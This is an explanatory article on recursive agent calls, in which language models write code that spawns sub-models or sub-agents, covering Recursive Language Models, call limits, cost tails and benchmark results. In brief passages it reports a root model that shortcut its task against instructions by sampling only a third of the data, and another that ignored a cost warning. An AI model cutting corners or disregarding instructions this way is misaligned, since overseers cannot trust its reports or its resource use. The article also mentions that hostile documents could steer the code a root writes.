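# Recursive agent calls: language models that spawn sub-agents from inside a program

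## What it means for a program to call a language model that can call others

In a recursive agent call, a language model writes a program, the program calls a language model, and the called model may write a program that does the same. Developers use this for jobs that are too large for one model to read or finish alone, such as searching a whole codebase for one kind of bug or answering a question from information spread across many web pages. Research groups have tested several versions of recursive calls, and as of late 2026 they are also an ordinary feature of commercial coding tools.

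A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can read in one call. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it acts through tools, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the results, and acts again. The harness is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and files, and enforces limits.

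### One job, three ways

Suppose a shop has 1,000 messages from customers, each about 100 tokens long. It wants to label every message as billing, delivery, fault or other, and then count the messages with each label.

The simplest approach is to paste everything into one prompt of about 100,000 tokens. Many models can take in that much text, but the ones researchers have tested on this kind of task do worse as the input grows. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models tasks that they do well one item at a time, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and put many items into a single input. Every model's performance dropped slightly at roughly 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger counts. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text, so 1,000 messages are likely to be hard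 to process together even if each is short. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that asks for judgements on many parts of a long input and then a combined answer, shows a similar decline. On its synthetic questions, GPT-5 scored 85.56 with 8,000 tokens of input and 46.36 with 128,000, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.94 to 62.42. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle longer inputs better.

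The shop could instead have the model delegate. The root is the model or agent that receives the user's task, and every other call descends from it. It can request a sub-agent, which is an agent with its own context window and tools, through a structured tool call. The root writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format and stops. The harness reads this request, starts the sub-agent, and puts the sub-agent's report into the root's context window. The root then reads the report and decides what to request next. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most sub-agents in Claude Code, a coding agent, start without the earlier conversation and work from a task message that the parent wrote. The parent gets back a summary.

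At 50 messages per sub-agent, the job takes 20 requests. The root writes all 20 and reads all 20 reports, and unless the sub-agents can open the messages from a file, the root also has to copy out 100,000 tokens of customer complaints. At one message per sub-agent it has to write 1,000 requests. (Many models can put several requests into one turn, which saves waiting but no writing.)

Or the root can write a short program:

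```python
from collections import Counter
KINDS = ["billing", "delivery", "fault", "other"]
labels = []
for message in messages:
    prompt = f"Answer with one word from {KINDS}.\n\n{message}"
    label = llm(prompt).strip().lower()
    if label not in KINDS:      # one retry after a bad answer
        label = llm("One word only. " + prompt).strip().lower()
    labels.append(label)
print(Counter(labels))
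```

The harness runs this in a REPL, an interactive programming session that executes code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. The variable `messages` already holds the text. The harness provides the function `llm`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. Each use of `llm` here is a sub-call, meaning a single call to a language model without tools, made by code that another model wrote.

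### What changes when the call sits inside code

The number 1,000 appears nowhere in the program. The loop makes one call for each message and one more for each bad answer, so the total is between 1,000 and 2,000, and the root model doesn't have to calculate it in advance. Given 50,000 messages, the same ten lines would make at least 50,000 calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026), in *Recursive Language Models*, treat this as the decisive difference from earlier designs, in which a model could delegate only the few tasks it spelled out itself.

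The program collects the answers in `labels`, and the root reads only what the last line prints, which is four totals (plus an extra category or two if some message got a bad answer twice). If a total looks odd, the root can write another line of code to inspect the messages counted in it.

The same mechanism works for ordinary tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. With structured calls, the model fetches each person's expenses in turn, which puts more than 2,000 lines into its context window, and adds them up by reading. With code, a script fetches the expenses, pausing at each call until the result arrives, then adds them up and compares them with the budgets. The model receives only the two or three names of those who overspent, so about 200 kilobytes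 of raw data are reduced to one kilobyte. On a set of complex research tasks, Anthropic measured a 37% fall in average token use, from 43,588 to 27,297. The gains in accuracy were smaller, with a rise from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval.

A root model that doesn't read the messages can miss patterns in them. If 300 of the "fault" messages complain about the same kettle lid, a root that prints only four totals will miss this, whereas a model that read the messages might have mentioned it. Anthropic accordingly lists tasks where the model should reason about every intermediate result among those that benefit less from this approach. The program can also repeat a mistake in the loop's prompt 1,000 times before any model looks at the output.

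Some tools fall between these two approaches. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental tool in Codex, the company's coding agent, that starts a worker agent for each row of a table, waits for the whole batch to finish and writes the results to a file. The root makes a single structured call, and the number of rows determines the number of workers. However, the root cannot add its own condition between rows, like the one in the retry above.

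In the ten lines, `llm` can start an agent instead of calling a bare model. Each pass through the loop then launches a sub-agent that can search, open files and run commands. Claude Code offers this as dynamic workflows. In the sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one agent lists the files in a folder, and the script then starts another agent for each file to check it for missing authentication. The number of agents in the run is unknown until the first one has answered.

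### When the called agent can call

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a Python function, `launch_subagent`, that starts a copy of the same agent on a smaller task and returns whatever kind of object the parent asked for. The copy can also use the function to start its own sub-agents, so the run forms a call tree, which is the record of which agent or model started which, with the root at the top.

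Researchers let models split tasks recursively well before 2025. In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), a model first attempted the whole task, and a planner was called only if the model reported failure. The planner wrote a short plan, typically three to five steps, and a fixed controller program put each step through the same procedure, down to a maximum depth. On TextCraft, a crafting game with nested recipes, this raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 19% without the planner to 52%. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) let the model decide when to split as it wrote. When the model produced a special marker, its output paused, a child started from the last line the parent had written, and only what the child explicitly printed was returned to the parent. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) gave the root agent a tool for starting other agents and let each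 child either do its task or split it again. On FanOutQA, whose questions draw on many Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o scored 0.394 alone and 0.494 with delegation, as graded by a model. In both THREAD and ReDel, the model still wrote out each delegation itself.

Recursion depth is the number of levels below the root, which is at depth 0. The labelling program makes a thousand calls but has depth 1, because the models it calls cannot call others. OpenAI counts this way for Codex, and so do Gandhi and colleagues, whose maximum depth of 2 on one benchmark means three levels including the root. In ADaPT, a maximum depth of 1 means the executor works alone, so comparing its figures with the others requires subtracting one.

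Fan-out is the number of children that one agent starts. If every agent above the bottom level starts *b* children and the tree has depth *d*, the total is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With a fan-out of 5, that gives:

| Depth | Agents at that depth | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |

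Four fifths of the agents in the largest tree are on its bottom level, so lowering the depth limit from 5 to 4 removes that share. The total also depends on how many sub-agents each agent spawns. The labelling loop makes a tree of 1,001 agents with a depth of only 1, and if each of its thousand children ran a loop of the same length, the total would exceed a million.

Real trees are less regular, since many agents do the work they receive instead of delegating it. But the agent software OpenClaw allows trees this large, with nesting to depth 5 and five children per agent by default, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The total can even exceed 3,906, because the limit covers only children active at the same time, so an agent whose first five have finished can start five more.

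### Caps, loops and chains

OpenClaw also limits how many sub-agents can run at once, with a default concurrency cap of 8. Suppose each of the 3,906 agents needs one minute of work and 20,000 tokens, and a parent waiting for its children doesn't count toward the cap. The tree could finish level by level in about six minutes without the cap, but would need a little over eight hours with it. Either way, it would use about 78 million tokens. The cap gives somebody more time to notice and stop the run, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents the tree calls for. OpenAI likewise says that Codex's cap on open threads "doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion". For workflows, Anthropic sets separate limits of 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in total per run.

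The one exception is a harness that refuses the extra call instead of queuing it, as Anthropic describes for sub-agents in Claude Code. The parent may then do the work itself or drop it, which makes the tree smaller, but only because of when the call happened to be made.

An agent stuck in a loop and a growing tree of agents are different faults and need different limits. The stuck agent runs a search, gets nothing useful, and runs the same search again. Its compute use grows in proportion to its running time. A step limit will stop it, but a depth limit won't, because the agent has started no others. In a growing tree, every agent may be behaving sensibly: it takes a few steps, divides its task, waits, and reports. No agent reaches its step limit, but total compute use still multiplies as agents start more agents.

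Code can make too many sub-calls without exceeding a limit on depth or steps. A `while` loop with a faulty exit condition can make sub-calls for hours at depth 1, while the harness counts only one step by the root. Zhang and colleagues note that each turn of their root can launch arbitrarily many sub-calls. To stop such a loop, the harness has to count calls.

Zhu and colleagues found a fault they named undercommitment, which looks like a mixture of the two above. An agent would wrongly decide that it lacked the tools for its task, assume that a child would have them, and pass on the whole task. The child then did the same, until the chain hit the depth limit or ran out of time. They used a rough rule, flagging any chain of three or more agents with at most one child each. This flagged 44.8% of GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, but only 0.5% of its runs on a travel-planning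 benchmark. The fan-out of such a chain is 1, so a depth limit keeps the total number of agents to just *d* + 1, but the task still fails.

### Three questions

These systems differ in what decides the next call. It may be a model that has read the previous result, a program that a model wrote before there were any results, or a fixed procedure written by a person, like the controller in ADaPT.

They also differ in what bounds the total number of calls. Limits on depth and on children bound it only when used together, and only if the limit on children counts every child an agent spawns over its lifetime. A ceiling on the number of calls bounds the total directly, as does a shared budget of calls, tokens or money that every call at every depth draws on.

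Calls also differ in how much of the work the caller can inspect. In the labelling job, the root reads four totals, but the labels stay in its variables and it can print any that need checking. Nested agents make this harder. In OpenClaw, each level receives reports only from its direct children, so a mistake by an agent at depth 3 reaches the main agent only if both intermediate agents keep it in their summaries.

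## A long prompt held as a variable: Recursive Language Models

In the labelling program, the shop's messages were already in a variable when the root began. Zhang and colleagues treat every prompt this way. Their recursive language model (RLM) accepts text and returns text, like an ordinary model, but the harness stores the input as a variable in a REPL and gives the root only a short description of it. The root has to write code to read any part of the text.

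This gets around two limits. The first is the context window, which for GPT-5 holds 272,000 tokens of input. The second is context rot, the decline in performance on long inputs, which starts well before the window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports this decline in tests of 18 models, even on simple tasks.

The decline is steeper on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 three tasks with inputs of about 8,000 tokens or more. GPT-5 scored well on long inputs when it only had to find one phrase in unrelated text. Its scores fell faster when the answer depended on almost every line, and faster still when the answer depended on pairs of lines.

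### The algorithm

An RLM run goes as follows.

1. The harness starts a REPL, stores the prompt in a variable, and adds a function that sends any text to a model and returns the answer.
2. The harness tells the root how long the prompt is, how it begins, and how to get at the rest.
3. The root writes a piece of code.
4. The harness runs the code. Whatever the code computes stays in variables, at full length.
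5. The harness adds the code to the root's history, along with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
6. If the code has set a variable called `Final`, the harness returns its value as the answer. If not, the run goes back to step 3.

The version in the experiments differs a little. Its instructions give the root the type and length of the text but not its opening, so the root usually starts by printing the first few lines. It makes sub-calls with the function `llm_query`. To finish, the root either names a variable to return or writes the answer itself. GPT-5 served as the root, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. In separate runs, Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model, did both jobs. All the results below use a recursion depth of at most 1.

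Zhang and colleagues compare this with a second algorithm that also has a loop, code execution and sub-calls, but contains three flaws that they consider common in agent designs.

If the whole prompt goes into the model's history, it has to fit in the context window. Once the history outgrows the window, the harness has to compact it by replacing earlier text with a summary. This works if the early details no longer matter, but not if the task is to count them.

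The model also has to write its entire final answer through an action called Finish, so the answer can't be longer than the model can output. An RLM can instead return a variable that code has assembled from thousands of results.

Lastly, the second algorithm separates running code from calling a sub-model, so a loop in the code can't make sub-calls. The model has to write out each one, as the root did with structured tool calls in the shop example.

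One baseline in the paper shows how much it matters where the prompt is stored. This baseline is a version of CodeAct, an agent that writes and runs Python, with a sub-call function in its REPL, so its code can loop over sub-calls. But the prompt is in the model's context window rather than in a variable, and CodeAct's instructions require the model to include all the data it needs in its code. To loop over 3,000 lines, the model would first have to retype them. With GPT-5, this agent scored 40.0 on one of the tests below, while GPT-5 without tools scored 44.0.

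### What limits the number of calls

Shortening the printed output puts a rough limit on the root. Call the context window *K* tokens, and suppose each turn adds *c* tokens of code and output to the history. After *n* turns the history holds *nc* tokens, so the window is full after about *K*/*c* turns. With GPT-5's 272,000 tokens and, say, 2,000 tokens a turn, that is 136 turns. (Turns that use less than their allowance leave room for more, so *K*/*c* is an estimate and not a strict ceiling.)

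Nothing similar limits the sub-calls. On a text of 3,182 lines, a double loop with one sub-call per pair of lines makes about five million sub-calls but adds only a few dozen tokens to the root's history. Zhang and colleagues list "exploding sub-call costs" among the side effects they leave to future work.

Other researchers have responded by no longer letting the root write the loop. Roy and Ji (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replace free-form code with a small library of fixed operations, which lets them prove that every run ends and calculate a bound on its cost in advance. Their version beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons. In *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), the root names a file and a prompt, and the harness makes one call per item with a fixed number of retries, much like the table tool in Codex. The number of items therefore limits the number of calls, but this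 makes the design less flexible, as it does with Codex's tool.

### One question from Oolong

Two of the paper's tests build on the Oolong benchmark. The input is a long list of general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?", each with a date and a user number. Every question belongs to one of six classes, depending on whether its answer is a number, a place, a person, an entity, an abbreviation or a description. A task might be to find the most common class or count the questions in a class. The input doesn't include the class labels, so the model has to classify nearly every line itself.

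Zhang and colleagues used 50 such tasks at a length of 131,000 tokens. By the construction rule in *Oolong*, this means 25 questions about each of two texts, so the variety is smaller than the number suggests. Answers that are a label, a date, a user or a comparison have to match exactly. For a numerical answer *ŷ* where the truth is *y*, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, off by five 0.24, and off by ten 0.06. This is harsh on a list of 3,000 items, because a program that labels 99% of them correctly could still score almost nothing for a count unless its mistakes cancelled out.

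Zhang and colleagues print one run in detail. The root was Qwen3-Coder, the text held 3,182 questions, and the task was to decide whether descriptions were more common than numbers, less common, or equally common. The root printed the first lines, split the text at the line breaks, and wrote a function that asked a model to classify a single question. After some trials it moved to batches of 30. In simplified form, the code that produced the answer was:

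```python
descriptions = numbers = 0
for i in range(0, 1000, 30):
    batch = questions[i:i+30]
    for label in classify(batch):        # a sub-call
        if "description" in label:
            descriptions += 1
        elif "numeric" in label:
            numbers += 1
print(descriptions, numbers)
```

The root read the two totals and answered that descriptions were less common, which was correct. The run cost $0.38.

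The `1000` in the loop means the program stopped after about a third of the questions. The root model estimated despite instructions not to. A sample of that size is enough to tell which of two classes is larger when the gap is wide, but if the task had required a count, the same shortcut would probably have scored close to zero. The number of sub-calls in this run was also a poor guide to the amount of work. At one call per batch, 1,000 questions need 34 sub-calls, but this step made 382. Most of them must have come from other code in the step or from a fallback that classified questions one at a time after an error.

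### Oolong-Pairs

Zhang and colleagues made a harder variant, Oolong-Pairs, with 20 tasks on texts of 32,000 tokens. Each task is to list every pair of users that meets some condition, such as both having asked at least one question whose answer is a description or an abbreviation. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

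The paper describes the work in this test as growing with the square of the input's length, which is true only if the model has to process each pair itself. An RLM can leave the pairing to code. In another printed run, on a text of 787 questions, Qwen3-Coder labelled the lines in batches of 100 and found 131 users who met the condition, and ordinary code then combined them into 8,515 pairs. The number of sub-calls grows only in proportion to the text, while the list of pairs grows with the square, which makes it hard for a model that has to write out its own answer.

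### Scores and costs

The next table shows scores, along with the average cost per task where Zhang and colleagues give one. It also includes CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about codebases of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. Some of these codebases are too large for a bare model's context window, which partly explains the low scores in that column.

| Method | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs | CodeQA |
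|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 24.0 ($0.13) |
| RLM with GPT-5, no sub-calls | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.18) |
| RLM with GPT-5, sub-calls | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| OpenCode with GPT-5, text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 | 64.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in a file | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) | 62.0 ($1.25) |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) | 20.0 ($0.13) |
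| RLM with Qwen3-Coder, no sub-calls | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) | 66.0 ($0.18) |
| RLM with Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 56.0 ($0.92) |

These figures come from the paper's May 2026 revision. The January version had 56.5 where the table has 56.0, and the revision's text still has a 28.4% gain on Oolong, which fits the older number. That percentage is relative to the starting score. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder both gained 12 points, which is a 27% gain for GPT-5 (from 44.0 to 56.0) and a 33% gain for Qwen3-Coder (from 36.0 to 48.0).

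On Oolong, GPT-5 scored lower with code but no sub-calls (36.0) than with neither (44.0). An experiment in *Oolong* helps to explain this. Adding the correct labels to the text improved bare models by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, so they can judge the items well enough but struggle to pick out the relevant ones and count them. Code counts perfectly but can't judge the items, so without sub-calls the root can classify a question only by printing and reading it or by writing a keyword rule. Zhang and colleagues saw runs fall back on keywords. With sub-calls, a model can judge the items while code counts them.

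On Oolong-Pairs, by contrast, holding the text and the answer in variables raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 43.9 without any sub-calls. Allowing sub-calls added another 14.1 points, so about three quarters of the gain came from the variables.

### The comparison with coding agents

The May revision also adds two coding agents, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Both did much better when the text was in a file than when it was in their prompt. On Oolong, OpenCode with GPT-5 rose from 32.0 to 52.0, and Claude Code from 40.2 to 48.0. These results support keeping a long text outside the context window. They also make the RLM look less distinctive, since its 4-point lead over OpenCode amounts to two tasks on a 50-task test.

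On Oolong-Pairs, the coding agents scored 4.8 and 6.5, far below even the RLM without sub-calls. This is probably because they had to write out their final reply, although the paper doesn't test this separately. If so, letting the agents submit a file as their answer might close much of the gap.

The RLM's 13% advantage over Claude Code, reported in the abstract, is the median of four relative gains. These range from zero on CodeQA to almost 800% on Oolong-Pairs, so the median is a poor guide to any one of them. The comparison also mixes a difference in method with a difference in model, because Claude Code ran on Opus 4.1 and the RLM on GPT-5, both from 2025. With the newer Opus 4.6, Ehrlich and Blackman found that their own product, which keeps the loop in the harness, beat Claude Code on Oolong at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens.

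### Do the sub-calls help?

On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 without sub-calls and 56.0 with them, at five times the cost. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the REPL makes long inputs manageable, while sub-calls help mainly when nearly every line matters. Questions about a codebase often depend on a few files, which a model can find by searching and then read without sub-calls.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, by a group at Apple (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), has since repeated the comparison with the same models. The table shows how many points each system gained or lost when it could make sub-calls, as reported by Zhang and colleagues and by the Apple group.

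| Test and root model | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Oolong, GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Oolong, Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 |
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 |

On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did better without sub-calls in the first study and GPT-5 did better with them, but both results reversed in the second. With 50 tasks, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so swings of this size aren't surprising. On Oolong, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons, but the largest gain, 20 points for GPT-5, shrank to 2.5 in the second study.

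Alizadeh and colleagues go further and argue that recursion isn't the main reason RLMs work. In their alternative, the root model writes eight programs for the same task, and the method chooses among them by whether their answers agree, the model's stated confidence at each step, and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, this scored 60.7 on Oolong, above the ordinary RLM with sub-calls. Adding sub-calls still helped, raising the score to 65.5, but choosing a good program seems to matter more, at least on these tests.

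### How the models used their freedom

The two root models used the same function very differently. On simple tasks, GPT-5 made around ten sub-calls, each with a large batch of text. Qwen3-Coder tended to make one sub-call per line, which came to hundreds or thousands.

The instructions for GPT-5 strongly encouraged sub-calls. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder the same instructions, it tried to use a sub-call for everything, so they added a warning that calls are expensive and that it should put about 200,000 characters into each. The warning reduced the problem, but Qwen3-Coder's correct runs on Oolong still averaged about 500 sub-calls. The harness does not enforce the warning, so a run can continue even if the model ignores it.

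On Oolong, GPT-5 also scored higher and split the task better on its first attempt when its instructions included sample runs, even from an unrelated task. The first attempt tended to affect the final score, although many runs recovered from a bad one.

The clearest case of a root delegating poorly comes from LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning whose problems consist of many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Zhang and colleagues then added detailed hints telling the root to break the problem into steps, pass each one to a sub-call, check the answers, and do no mathematics itself. With these hints, the RLM solved 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science, and 65.6% overall. Similar hints lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6% when it had no REPL. The root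 already had access to sub-calls but lacked a good plan for using them. Here a person supplied the plan, which moves some of the control from the model back to whoever writes its instructions.

### A cheap median and an expensive tail

The median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, partly because the root reads only small parts of the text and partly because GPT-5-mini does much of the remaining reading at a lower price. The comparison would be less favourable to the RLM if GPT-5 answered its own sub-calls.

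The RLM's average cost is higher than that of a typical run because a few runs cost far more than the rest. On Oolong, GPT-5 alone averaged $0.14 per task, with a standard deviation of $0.02. The RLM averaged $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Because costs can't be negative, a spread this large relative to the mean must come from a small number of very expensive runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to the root model struggling to find an answer. A budget based on the cost of a typical run will therefore be too low.

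Sub-calls don't always make a run more expensive. On Oolong-Pairs, the RLM with GPT-5 cost $0.69 per task without sub-calls and $0.33 with them. Presumably, a root model that can't get labels from sub-calls uses more turns trying to get them another way.

RLMs are a poor choice for short inputs. In tests that varied input length, the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens and did slightly worse below that. Alizadeh and colleagues found that RLMs mostly lose to the bare model when the text fits in its window. That is too strong for Oolong at 131,000 tokens, which fits easily in GPT-5's window and where their own RLM scored 53.0 against 44.0 for GPT-5 alone. Ehrlich and Blackman also point out that starting a REPL and running code causes delay and expense even for quick questions, which are the majority.

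### Training a small model as the root

Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, did badly as an RLM because it couldn't write good enough code. Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate the much larger Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder as the root on 750 unrelated long-text tasks, which gave 2,250 runs. They kept 1,072 after throwing out those that scored zero or ended after one turn. Each turn by the root became a separate training example, with the history so far as input and the root's next piece of code as the desired output.

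They trained the small model only for the root's role, because they reasoned that it could already handle a sub-call, which is an ordinary request, and that the hard part is using the REPL and choosing when to make a sub-call. They first had to correct the training examples, because a model trained on the raw runs copied the large model's mistakes. The large model had misused the command for writing a final answer in 16% of turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%.

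Training took 48 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, outperformed the original by a median of 28.3% in relative terms across the paper's four main tests. It was also more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes and better decisions. In a separate experiment, a model half that size, trained with reinforcement learning on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, improved its performance on texts of up to a million tokens.

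### What didn't work

An appendix to the paper describes failures involving models that program poorly, instructions that suit only one model, and models that reason at length before they answer. Running Qwen3-235B-A22B as an RLM raised its Oolong score only from 30% to 38%, because several runs reached their output limit while still reasoning.

Detecting when a run had finished was also a problem. The root signals this by wrapping its answer in a special command, but models sometimes wrapped a plan in it instead. In the Oolong-Pairs run with 131 users, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder had the full list of pairs in a variable by the end of its first step, but its attempt to return it failed. It then checked its work, started again, and repeated the whole classification five times with new sub-calls. When the harness prompted it for an answer, the root wrote out an incorrect one itself instead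 of returning the list stored in the REPL. The algorithm should have prevented this, but the version used in the experiments still let the root write its own answer.

The experiments were also slow because each sub-call had to finish before the next could start. The current software, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe in *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026), can run a batch of sub-calls in parallel, up to a concurrency cap. By default, the root's code runs on the user's machine. The developers consider this reasonable for low-risk local work but advise against it in production, and they warn of problems when malicious users can influence the prompts. A hostile text may also influence the code the root writes after reading it, so anyone who runs an RLM on documents from strangers needs one of the isolated environments the software also supports.

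## Letting the called model make calls: depth-2 tests and the Recursive Agent Harness

In every RLM result so far, the root could call a model, but the called model could only answer. With a depth limit of 2, the called model also gets a REPL and can make calls from it. Theory gives a strong reason to think depth matters. The experiments are harder to interpret because in most of them something else changed along with the depth.

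### Call and return

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a system that is close to the simplest possible recursive one. The model has no REPL and no files. To delegate, it writes a subtask between two call markers. The software then pauses the model's context and starts the same model in a new one that contains only the subtask. This child works until it writes an answer between two return markers. The software then discards the child's context and appends the answer to the parent's. A child can also make calls, so the contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

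Each context has to fit in the context window, but the stack as a whole doesn't. The paused contexts can wait on a disk, and their total size may be far larger. Yang and colleagues work out what such a model can compute when no single context may exceed *S* tokens. The answer depends on how deep the stack may go. They count the root as depth 1, so their depth 2 is what Zhang and colleagues call depth 1. (Their introduction slips into the other convention once.)

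| Levels of calls below the root | Depth, counting the root as 1 | What the model can compute | If *S* is polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Roughly *S* steps, and at most about *S*² | Problems in P |
| A fixed number | Constant | Anything that needs memory of about *S* | Problems in PSPACE |
| No limit | Unbounded | Anything that takes up to about 2^*S* steps | Problems in EXPTIME |

In the last column, *S* may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, PSPACE the class it can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME the class it can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME provably contains problems outside P, so unlimited recursion can solve problems that a model without calls can't solve in a context of that size. Researchers widely believe that EXPTIME is also larger than PSPACE.

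In the middle row, the stack has at most three contexts, so it never holds more than 3*S* tokens, however long the run. This makes it as powerful as a model that works in one context and replaces its history with a summary whenever it runs out of room. Yang and colleagues prove that no method confined to one context can beat summarizing.

The model reaches the bottom row by using calls to recompute earlier values instead of storing them. In a computation that runs for a million steps, a call finds the final contents of one memory cell by making further calls for the contents of a few cells one step earlier. Those calls do the same for the step before, and so on back to the input. Each call needs room only for the input, plus a step number and a cell number that together take a few dozen bits. But the stack may get a million contexts deep, and the same values are recomputed many times unless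 the software saves the answers, which the basic version doesn't do.

So the gain comes from unlimited depth. A harness that allows three levels, or five like OpenClaw, belongs in the middle row, where raising the limit from one to five adds nothing fundamental.

Yang and colleagues put RLMs in the middle row as well. That is debatable even on their own terms, because their bound counts everything a call stores, and the variables in an RLM's REPL can be much longer than its context window. A Python program with enough memory and time can run a very long computation with no model calls.

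### From theorems to trained models

The proofs show that some fixed-size transformer carries out every step correctly. They don't show that training would find it, or that a model without such training would choose useful subtasks. They also make no allowance for mistakes. If a task needs 1,000 calls and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Yang and colleagues reply that one long chain of reasoning has the same weakness, and that deleting a child's reasoning keeps the errors in it from reaching the parent, although a wrong answer still gets through. They also point out that recursion doesn't help a model find a phrase hidden in a long document, because some call still has to read or search the text.

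In their own experiments, they trained models on recursive runs, including Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that learned to solve logic puzzles by backtracking. In each puzzle, the model has to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. It got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Its training included no hard puzzles, on which guessing gets 50%. GPT-4o got 48.8% on the hard puzzles, but it wasn't trained for the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from that of training.

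Their second experiment is fairer. They trained three copies of a tiny model on the same searches through positions in 4×4 Go. The first copy wrote each search as a single long text, the second could erase and summarize earlier parts, and the third was recursive, using calls and returns. On searches longer than those in training, the first copy reproduced 1.0% of the searches exactly, the second 5.6% and the third 38.5%. On ordinary test positions, the recursive copy needed at most 54 tokens of context, while the copy that wrote everything out needed up to 16,356.

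A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. When test problems resemble the training problems, a model that reads the whole text catches up once it has enough data. It fails on longer problems, possibly because it has learned a shortcut. If an inner step's value happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a model that can see the value learns to copy it, while a child that sees only its own subtask can't. This is a good argument for separate contexts, but it applies equally to one level of calls and to five.

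### DeepSeek and Kimi at depth 2

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested depth 2 on models that nobody had trained for it. Wang ran the RLM software with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on a simple retrieval task (find a number hidden in unrelated text) and on Oolong. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model and test | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
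| DeepSeek, retrieval | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi, retrieval | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek, Oolong | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi, Oolong | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The first column has no REPL, unlike the depth-0 RLM that Zhang and colleagues tested. The second column therefore adds both the REPL and the sub-calls.

The retrieval task took DeepSeek 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang calls this growth exponential, but three points are too few to show that, and the first increase is 25-fold while the second is about fourfold. DeepSeek's average token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so extra text doesn't explain the extra time. Wang suspects that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in loops of small, sequential calls.

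Wang describes three types of failure, with an example of each.

In the first, the model stopped using the text and answered from memory. The question asked for "the special magic numbers for unknown" in the text, and DeepSeek at depth 2 replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang blames deep recursion for this, but the question looks faulty. Questions of this kind normally name a key word, and "unknown" may be a placeholder that the script failed to fill. A model given the whole text could still find the hidden number, but a child given only the question would have had no way to find it. The printed example doesn't show what the child received.

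In the second, the model mixed up the REPL with its reply to the user. Kimi was asked for an answer in the form "Answer: number", but after more than 20 minutes it returned Python code that set a variable to 5 and printed it. The same mix-up also happened at depth 1, so deeper recursion didn't cause it.

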